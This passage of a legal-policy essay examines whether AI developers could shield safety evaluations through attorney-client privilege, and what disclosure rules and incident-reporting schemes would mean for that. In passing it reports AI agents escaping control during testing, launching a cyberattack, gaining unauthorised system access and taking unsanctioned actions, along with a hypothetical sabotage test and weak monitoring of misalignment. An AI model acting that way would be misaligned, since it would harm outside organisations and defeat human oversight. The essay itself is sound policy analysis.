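On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. Curi (2026) broke the story on the news site Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Curi's source said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas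 OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

A company that withholds documents from the FTC as privileged has to list them in a log. If the agency disputes the claim, it must ask a federal court to enforce its demand. The most useful precedent for a developer is *FTC v. Boehringer Ingelheim* (2018). The agency wanted financial analyses that a drug company's general counsel had requested while the company was settling a patent lawsuit. Executives had also used them to decide whether the settlement made business sense. In another opinion by Judge Kavanaugh, the D.C. Circuit protected the analyses because legal advice had been one of their significant purposes.

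A developer could compare a safety evaluation to those analyses if its general counsel requested the evaluation, though the comparison is weaker if the company's framework already called for one. The FTC can also seek enforcement wherever a company does business, so it could go to court in California, where judges are not bound by the D.C. Circuit's looser standard.

A company under investigation that gives the government a privileged report to show cooperation usually cannot regain the privilege. Most federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit in 2012, have held that the company loses the privilege against private plaintiffs too.

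### What a system card gives away

A developer that publishes a test result can no longer claim the result is confidential. It is less clear whether the developer also loses privilege over the logs and drafts behind the result. This matters only if those records were privileged to begin with, and most release evaluations probably are not.

*In re von Bulow* (1987) is the leading case on how publication affects privilege. Alan Dershowitz had written a book about defending Claus von Bülow, who was accused of trying to murder his wife, and her children wanted the lawyer-client conversations behind it for their civil suit. The Second Circuit held that publishing the book waived privilege only for what it revealed, because von Bülow had not used it to gain an advantage in court. But in 1996 a federal magistrate judge in New York ruled that the bank Kidder, Peabody had to disclose the lawyers'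 interview records behind a law firm's report on a trading scandal there. Kidder had published the report and had also relied on it in litigation and before government agencies.

By that reasoning, a developer that published the 3% failure rate from the law-firm test would not automatically have to produce the logs of the 12 failures. It probably would have to produce them if it later told a jury that the system card proved how carefully it had tested. Georgia-Pacific lost protection for its asbestos data partly because it planned to use its published studies in this way.

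Federal Rule of Evidence 502 sets a similar limit, but only for disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. An intentional waiver extends to undisclosed material only if it concerns the same subject and "ought in fairness" to be considered together with what the company disclosed. If Anthropic gave the FTC one privileged report, this rule would help it keep related reports privileged, but would not restore protection for the one it disclosed.

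The rule's wording does not cover a system card on a website or a filing with the European Commission, and probably not a routine filing with a California agency. Judges must rely on older cases such as *von Bulow* for those disclosures. Rule 502(d) lets a federal judge order that a disclosure connected with a pending case does not waive legal protection in that case or any other. A company that is only under investigation has no pending case in which to ask for such an order.

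Developers can also argue that publishing what a statute requires does not waive privilege, since waiver normally requires a voluntary act. That argument would cover the bare summaries that SB 53 demands. It would be less convincing for the many extra pages in a typical system card, because the California Legislature encouraged fuller disclosures without requiring them. A cautious lawyer might therefore conclude that a short system card is safest.

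A developer that shows an outside evaluator its law firm's report will usually waive attorney-client privilege, though any work-product protection may survive if the evaluator has agreed to keep the report confidential. Giving the evaluator access only to the model reveals no legal advice, but an opponent can still subpoena the evaluator for its own results. The developer also has to disclose in its published summary how far outside evaluators were involved. Axios's source said the FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations.

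### Tests that no law reaches

SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test. Each developer writes its own framework, so a company that found sabotage tests embarrassing could remove them from its framework, publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and have its lawyers run the tests privately. Critics would see the change but not the later results. Many other tests were never in a framework, because the harm they measure is too small to count as catastrophic. For example, SB 53 does not require a developer to publish an evaluation of whether its chatbot encourages self-harm, though the results may matter a great deal in a bereaved family's lawsuit.

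A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because that duty begins when it makes the model available to others. It must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The word "any" seems to include assessments that lawyers ordered, even outside the framework. The redaction rules apply only to published documents, so they do not justify omitting such an assessment, but the state may never learn that it exists. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that the Act's duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

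Even a required summary may reveal little. A developer could honestly summarize 12 failures in 400 as "The model rarely sabotaged its tasks," and neither state sets a minimum level of detail for results. A developer that retrained and retested the model might describe only the final round of tests. Developers must keep the text they redact for five years, but that duty doesn't cover anything they left out of the summary in the first place.

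In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to disclose evidence and empowers government to verify it, and they think California needs stronger evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent verification and AI auditors, but the registry of auditors is not due until January 1, 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). In November his administration recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such testing would cover models before release and produce results that the developer's lawyers had not commissioned, but the legislature would have to make it law.

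## How likely are AI developers to route safety research through lawyers?

Nothing stops a developer from hiring a law firm to run a test that its published framework leaves out. Developers probably won't do this with the tests they use to decide whether to release a model, because engineers and managers need the results. They are much more likely to do it when investigating an accident or preparing for a lawsuit, and lawyers probably direct some of that work already.

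### What lawsuits do to the incentive

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its experimental agents had launched that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies heavily on what the company knew. It alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company lawyer reading it would see that an internal report predicting a failure could become evidence if the failure happens.

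According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. In its summary of the dispute, the state does not attribute the redactions to privilege.

OpenAI also faces lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families and the provincial government allege that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies. OpenAI had removed one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025, but a second stayed active. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's arguments for keeping the shooter's conversations sealed. This ruling does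 not affect safety evaluations, because it concerns public access to court records rather than privilege, which determines whether the other side can get a document at all. But the families have an obvious reason to ask for any tests of how ChatGPT responds to violent users, or of how reliably OpenAI catches banned users who return.

Lawsuits like these also make a privilege claim easier to win. A developer being sued over violent conversations can plausibly say its lawyers ordered a new test because of the suit. Law firms already advertise privileged red teaming, so the developer would not have to invent the arrangement.

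Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, use the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to classify how AI companies might mishandle evidence of risk. A company can influence what research happens, control who sees it, shape how far people trust it, or avoid acknowledging a risk. Tobacco lawyers did all of these, but privilege mainly helps with controlling who sees the research. The classification shows what companies could do and have an incentive to do, but it is not evidence of how often AI developers do it. The paper's policy options include both limiting confidentiality protections and "expanding legal privileges", so Ezell and Bucknall do not see privilege only as a way to conceal research.

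### Why developers might not want to

Companies often kept data breach reports legally privileged by withholding them from their own engineers. If an AI developer did this with safety tests, its engineers would not see the results, and each new model might have the same faults as the last.

Developers also publish findings they might be expected to hide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed and found the fourth case there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

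In October 2026 Anthropic also published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, its analysis of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It says that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had already reported the incident, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret. The company had more choice about what to include in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other awkward disclosures, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

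Most of these examples come from one company, so they are weak evidence about its rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is some evidence of openness elsewhere. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce liability for responsible developers. It cites research on nuclear operators in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that records of good governance can have this effect. That is plausible for a developer that finds a fault and fixes it. But a record of a fault that the developer found and ignored would increase its liability, and its lawyers would most want to shield that record from disclosure.

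### What outside reviewers may publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks several times, under terms that have changed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

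Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers do not say that the missing examples were privileged. Anthropic showed those examples to outsiders who then criticised the company in public, which suggests it was not trying to keep them from opponents in court.

That month Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and had no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and did so extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate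 other AI developers".

The missing information can matter for safety. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. The public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic withheld its less certain estimate from the public by editing the report, apparently without claiming privilege.

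### Tobacco and AI compared

| | Tobacco companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | Special projects mainly recruited witnesses and looked for other causes of disease | Most evaluations inform decisions about training and release |
| Known litigation | Smoking suits from 1954 onward | Growing number of suits over several kinds of harm |
| Joint industry body | Council for Tobacco Research, with lawyers choosing the special projects | Frontier Model Forum, with no public sign of lawyers choosing research |
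| Dependence on the results | Companies could sell cigarettes without them | Engineers need them to improve models |
| Public reporting | Voluntary promises to support research | Laws that require summaries of some tests |

The tobacco and AI industries are most alike in facing lawsuits, but the lawsuits differ. Tobacco companies defended the same claim about much the same product for decades, which made a long-running shared research programme worthwhile. AI developers face varied claims about models they replace within months, so a test that lawyers order for one case may be little use in the next.

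The comparison of industry bodies is weaker. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that the Frontier Model Forum's mandate includes sharing safety information with government, academia and civil society. The forum's May 2026 issue brief made preliminary recommendations for how developers should share information and report incidents (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The forum could in theory become a channel for research that lawyers choose, but its members compete over the knowledge they would have to pool. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence specifically to keep it from other developers.

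AI safety research differs from the special projects in its purpose and in how much the company depends on it. The tobacco companies' own laboratories are a closer match for AI safety teams, because their scientists studied the product itself and sometimes found ways to improve it. A company that needs research may still not use it: R.J. Reynolds's lawyers reportedly suppressed a method for removing carbon monoxide from smoke. But Reynolds could keep selling its old cigarettes, whereas an AI developer that stopped learning from its tests would soon fall behind its competitors.

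Another difference, Hiscott (2025) notes in *Smokescreen*, is that some leading figures in AI publicly stress its dangers. Her cynical reading is that they may do this to persuade regulators to rely on them. Tobacco companies hid research partly to protect their public claim that nobody had proved smoking harmful. A developer that openly warns of catastrophe has no such claim to protect, but if it promised adequate safeguards, it may still want to hide evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

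In one respect, secrecy could do more harm in AI than it did in tobacco. Outside scientists could study smokers without the companies' help, and by 1954 they had published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. But outsiders can't test a model that a developer uses only internally unless the developer lets them. If the developer's lawyers kept its own test results private, there might be no independent research to replace them.

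### Cheaper ways to keep results quiet

A developer that mainly wants to avoid bad publicity or helping its rivals can call its results trade secrets. Its engineers can then use them freely, which they often could not do if the company wanted to preserve privilege. Contracts with outside evaluators, such as those giving Anthropic the right to redact, work in a similar way. Neither gives much protection in a lawsuit, since a judge can order a company to hand over confidential material on condition that the other side does not publish it. Privilege is therefore worth its drawbacks mainly to a company worried about plaintiffs and regulators.

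A company might have its staff report findings orally to keep them from plaintiffs, as lawyers often do after data breaches. People share findings orally for innocent reasons too, and Anthropic gave METR some non-public evidence orally for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But AI testing creates records automatically. A company that can search 481 million transcripts has a written account of what its models did, even if nobody writes a report. Oral reporting would hide the staff's conclusions, but a plaintiff with the logs could hire experts to reach their own. Deleting the logs would be risky once the company could foresee a lawsuit.

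A developer could also skip a test, leaving no results to find. For harms that no framework covers, such as a chatbot's effect on users with delusions, this is probably the most tempting alternative to routing research through lawyers. It is also legally risky, because courts can find a company negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. A court could apply the same reasoning to a cheap safety test that a developer chose to skip.

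Developers have the most reason to use lawyers for inquiries after an incident. The company expects to be sued, the facts are embarrassing, and it can give engineers a separate account of what to fix. Tests for risks such as self-harm or violence come next, because families are already suing and the law often does not require the developer to publish results. Routine tests for catastrophic risks are the least likely to go through lawyers, since developers have promised to run them and must publish summaries when they release a model.

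### Would anyone know?

There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has routed its safety evaluations through lawyers to keep them private. The nearest example is OpenAI's failed attempt to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and responses, which concerned copyright.

This absence of evidence is only weak evidence against the practice, because a successful arrangement would leave few public traces. The required summaries of test results do not have to include whether a lawyer ordered the test, and most of the lawsuits are too recent to have produced rulings on privilege. The tobacco lawyers' role in special projects stayed largely hidden for more than 20 years, and the messages about Meta's research surfaced only because Meta had produced them.

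Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one frontier developer has routed safety research through lawyers, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about it by now if so. If the public has heard nothing, the 30% estimate should fall only to about 26%. These figures are illustrative, but the drop stays small unless secret testing would probably have become public already.

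METR's access makes such an arrangement somewhat less likely at Anthropic, since six people with broad access might notice that the company was running important tests elsewhere. But METR's statements about redactions cover only what Anthropic removed from its reports, not records METR never knew existed. If a developer is using lawyers this way, the first sign may be a privilege log entry in the California or Tumbler Ridge cases that describes test results engineers sent to outside counsel.

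## Can the law protect candid testing without hiding the results?

Companies have a reason to test less or to write less down if any bad test result can become evidence in a lawsuit. But if the law keeps the results private, customers and regulators may never learn of a danger. Courts and legislatures have faced this conflict since at least 1970, in medicine, aviation and cybersecurity. Most of their answers protect the safety work itself, whether or not a lawyer took part.

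### A privilege for self-criticism

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a malpractice plaintiff asked for the minutes of staff meetings about Frank Bredice's death. Judge Corcoran of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request. The hospital's doctors met regularly to review deaths, complications and mistaken diagnoses, as an accreditation body recommended, on the understanding that their discussions were confidential. Corcoran thought they would stop criticising each other's work if malpractice plaintiffs could read the minutes. He gave the minutes a "qualified privilege", which a plaintiff could overcome only in extraordinary circumstances.

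Some courts extended this idea to companies that examine their own conduct, under what became known as the self-critical analysis privilege, but most courts have not adopted it. The best-known refusal came in the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on deck. He blamed oil from a leaking fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial court let the company withhold most of them and ruled against Dowling.

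The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that no such privilege covers routine safety reviews before an accident. It reasoned that companies have other reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputations. Carmakers kept testing even after a cost memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The judges also warned that protecting manufacturers' safety reviews would obstruct claims that a company had fraudulently hidden a health hazard, citing a cigarette case as an example. They were more sympathetic to protecting investigations after an accident, because they thought disclosure was more likely to inhibit candour there.

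In *In re Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company* (2000), the Fifth Circuit refused to recognise the self-critical analysis privilege when a government agency investigating a factory explosion sought safety documents from before the accident. A few companies have won protection. In *Block Island Fishing, Inc.* (2018), a Massachusetts federal court applied the privilege to a review after a collision. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes a ruling that protected American Airlines' safety reports, though the plaintiffs alleged age discrimination, not injury. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026) says such protection survives only in very narrow forms, mostly medical, and calls anything broader an urban myth.

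An AI developer's release evaluation closely resembles the safety committee's work in *Dowling*, so the privilege would probably not cover it. The privilege would be somewhat more likely to cover an inquiry into an accident.

Neither Corcoran nor the Ninth Circuit had much evidence of how people respond to the risk of disclosure. Corcoran heard testimony from one doctor, and the Ninth Circuit relied on its own expectations of how companies behave. The interviews about data breaches suggest that each was partly right, since lawyers' fear of disclosure led to fewer written reports but seemed to deter few companies from testing.

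### Hospitals, pilots and hacked companies

Legislatures and agencies have created narrower protections, which differ in what they leave open.

| | What is protected | From whom | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis privilege | Mainly opinions and recommendations, where a court accepts the privilege | Plaintiffs who cannot show a strong need | Usually the facts |
| Patient-safety law (2005) | Analysis prepared for a patient safety organisation | Plaintiffs and most other outsiders | Medical records and other original records |
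| Confidential aviation reporting | The reporter's identity, with limited immunity from penalties | The aviation regulator | Anonymised reports and safety bulletins |
| Cyber-threat sharing law (2015) | Threat information sent through a federal process | People suing over the act of sharing | The company's own evidence about a breach |

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of medical errors to an outside patient safety organisation, which can compare errors across hospitals. Plaintiffs normally cannot obtain that analysis, but they can still get the patient's medical record. Parties still dispute why a report was created, and patients' lawyers have argued that a report loses protection if the hospital did not create it solely for the outside organisation.

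A hospital acting in bad faith could label a damaging analysis as patient-safety work, but it could not hide the notes of the operation. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to those notes is the log of what it did in a test. A similar law for AI would therefore have to exclude these logs from protection, or it would protect the evidence along with the analysis.

Aviation's reporting system protects pilots who report their own mistakes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes reporting himself to NASA after he misheard a radio call and flew through a corner of controlled airspace. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration and cannot punish pilots. It protected his identity, and reporting promptly gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. His story explains why a pilot would come forward, but it does not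 show how many pilots would have stayed silent without the immunity or whether their reports prevented accidents.

This system is hard to abuse because deliberate violations fall outside the immunity Accascina describes, and air traffic controllers can often see that a plane is in the wrong place even if no one reports it. The system also gives an airline no general protection against a passenger's lawsuit.

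The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to encourage companies to share information about threats. As Schwarcz and colleagues described it in 2023, a company that used the required federal process was protected from liability for sharing and did not waive any existing privilege. A 2022 act provides similar assurances for compulsory incident reports from critical industries such as energy and finance. Neither act prevents plaintiffs from using the shared information in a lawsuit over the breach itself. The acts also do little to make companies investigate properly, so a company acting in bad faith could avoid learning much and then have little to share.

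The 2015 act was also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until January 30, 2026. Any protection after that date depends on further renewals.

### Protecting research but not half-truths

The Minnesota tobacco rulings prompted Imwinkelried and McCall (1999), in their paper *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc.*, to propose a protection for product-safety research. They agreed that the cigarette companies should have had to hand over their research, but thought the rulings' reasoning would discourage honest companies from doing safety research. Such research nearly always has a business purpose, so the ordinary privileges rarely cover it. A manufacturer that hires an expert after an accident therefore gets more protection than one that looks for dangers beforehand.

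Imwinkelried and McCall cited Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's research director, who had written that the threat of lawsuits kept the industry's scientists from making a vital contribution to research on smoking and health. They thought this research could have produced a safer cigarette and saved tens of thousands of lives. Wakeham's complaint is good evidence that lawsuits influenced the companies, but weaker evidence that privilege would have changed their behaviour, because the companies also wanted to keep telling the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful.

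Imwinkelried and McCall proposed applying a qualified self-critical analysis privilege to this research. In their example of a safety report, plaintiffs could read the description of the product but not the findings or recommendations. Plaintiffs could dispute whether the privilege covered the methods and data, but Imwinkelried and McCall expected a judge to protect those too. This goes too far for AI evaluations, because the company in the 400-task sabotage test could keep the 3% failure rate private along with its engineers' ideas for reducing it.

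To prevent abuse, Imwinkelried and McCall relied on an exception for material that a company puts "in issue" through a misleading partial disclosure. If a company disclosed the favourable phase of a two-phase study and withheld the unfavourable one, a court could order it to disclose both. They would have used this exception against the tobacco companies because those companies had publicly promised objective research. The exception might also apply to a developer that advertised a clean final round of tests while hiding the failures in an earlier round.

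The exception would not apply to a company that kept both rounds secret, so a company acting in bad faith could benefit from this proposal by disclosing neither. To use the exception, a plaintiff would also have to find out that the unfavourable study existed.

The proposal also had less legal support than Imwinkelried and McCall suggested. They cited *Dowling* as giving "solid recognition" to the privilege, but in that case the Ninth Circuit left open whether the privilege existed, and the safety reviews it refused to protect were much like the research they had in mind.

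Imwinkelried and McCall's other model was Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. They argued that the studies leading to a repair deserve protection too. Courts disagree. In *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu* (2019), a case about a death in the line of duty, a federal judge in Hawaii admitted the city's investigation report but excluded its four pages of recommendations. That division makes sense after an accident, because the jury learns what went wrong and the city isn't penalised for proposing improvements. But Rule 407 only limits what a jury hears, so a company worried about discovery would gain little from it.

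### Confidentiality without the lawyers

Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a privilege that would begin with a cyberattack, regardless of who led the response. It would cover discussions among the company's own engineers as well as outside experts' reports. The company could show a report to its insurer or a regulator without losing protection against plaintiffs. Engineers could then read the full findings, and the company would have no legal reason to hire a law firm just to keep them private. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggested a rule like Rule 407 for security improvements made after an attack.

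In return, companies would have to disclose more evidence. One option is to extend the 2022 act's reporting duties to all serious incidents. But a company writing its own report could still leave things out, and nobody could later recover data it had failed to collect. A more ambitious option is to require companies to preserve server logs, disk images and other forensic evidence through a separate process, and give them to plaintiffs in discovery. Automated tools could turn some of the raw data into readable reports.

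Schwarcz and his colleagues would not extend their privilege to security tests done before an attack, because few companies seemed to be avoiding those tests. Earlier proposals for a cybersecurity privilege did include them. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group that made one of those proposals, admitted that its proposal rested on a "contestable assumption" that the risk of disclosure discourages good security.

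This arrangement, at least in its more ambitious form, protects best against bad faith, because a company that had ignored warnings could not hide them or the logs. The company might still relabel ordinary security work as incident response, so judges would have to decide when an incident began. It might also stop collecting revealing data before anything went wrong, unless the law required it to continue.

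The same division could work for AI. If a developer's agents broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, the developer's analysis of why this happened would be privileged, but the victim could get the agents' transcripts and hire its own experts. Some transcripts would contain personal data or instructions for attacks, so a court would need to restrict who could see them. Ordinary release evaluations would get no new protection, which seems right unless better evidence shows that disclosure is deterring developers from running them.

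### What people have proposed for AI

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says companies are best placed to explain AI failures but are reluctant to document them for fear of lawsuits. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. He advises companies to gather incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements "in a way that does not increase corporate liabilities". This could get faults fixed, but it would again put lawyers between the evidence and the engineers. An engineer who receives a requirement without the incident behind it may fix a symptom without finding the cause.

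He advises governments to begin with security incidents, since they already know how to share information about software vulnerabilities. Starting there is politically easier, but it would leave out harms such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

Several other proposals borrow from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to confidential reporting and limited immunity as ways to encourage disclosure. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI, proposes a confidential system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no regulatory powers. It would also protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act and create independent investigators.

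*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends a similar approach for the AI Act, citing an EU aviation regulation that requires reporting and avoids punishing the person who reports. But the AI Act's duty falls on companies, and forgiving an engineer who admits a mistake is easier to justify than forgiving a company that profited from taking the risk.

The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, where organisations would share security failures. Accascina supports the idea but objects that the exchange has no neutral public body like NASA, and that governments would join only as "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied on CircleID that lawmakers would be unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after the containment failures of summer 2026. He added that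 nobody outside a developer can watch its models the way air traffic controllers watch planes. This second point is a serious objection to any voluntary system, because a company acting in bad faith could report only its minor failures.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likewise calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants compulsory reporting backed by a power to investigate. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a confidential channel for incident reports from developers and the public. It would also override parts of the California and New York laws on AI safety. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for omitting whistleblower protections that an earlier proposal had included. An engineer who knew that a company's report was incomplete could use the channel to send a correction, but would have no new protection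 from being fired for it.

Most of these proposals concern incidents, so they might not cover the 12 failures in the sabotage test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses including near misses. A broad definition of a near miss could cover serious test failures before anyone was harmed.

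Kierans and colleagues suggest changing developers' liability instead of hiding the evidence. Their model for encouraging AI developers to document their safety work is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A cap could make developers less afraid to keep records, all of which would remain open to discovery. But it would not reduce the harm an accident could do, and victims whose losses exceeded the cap might have to bear the rest.
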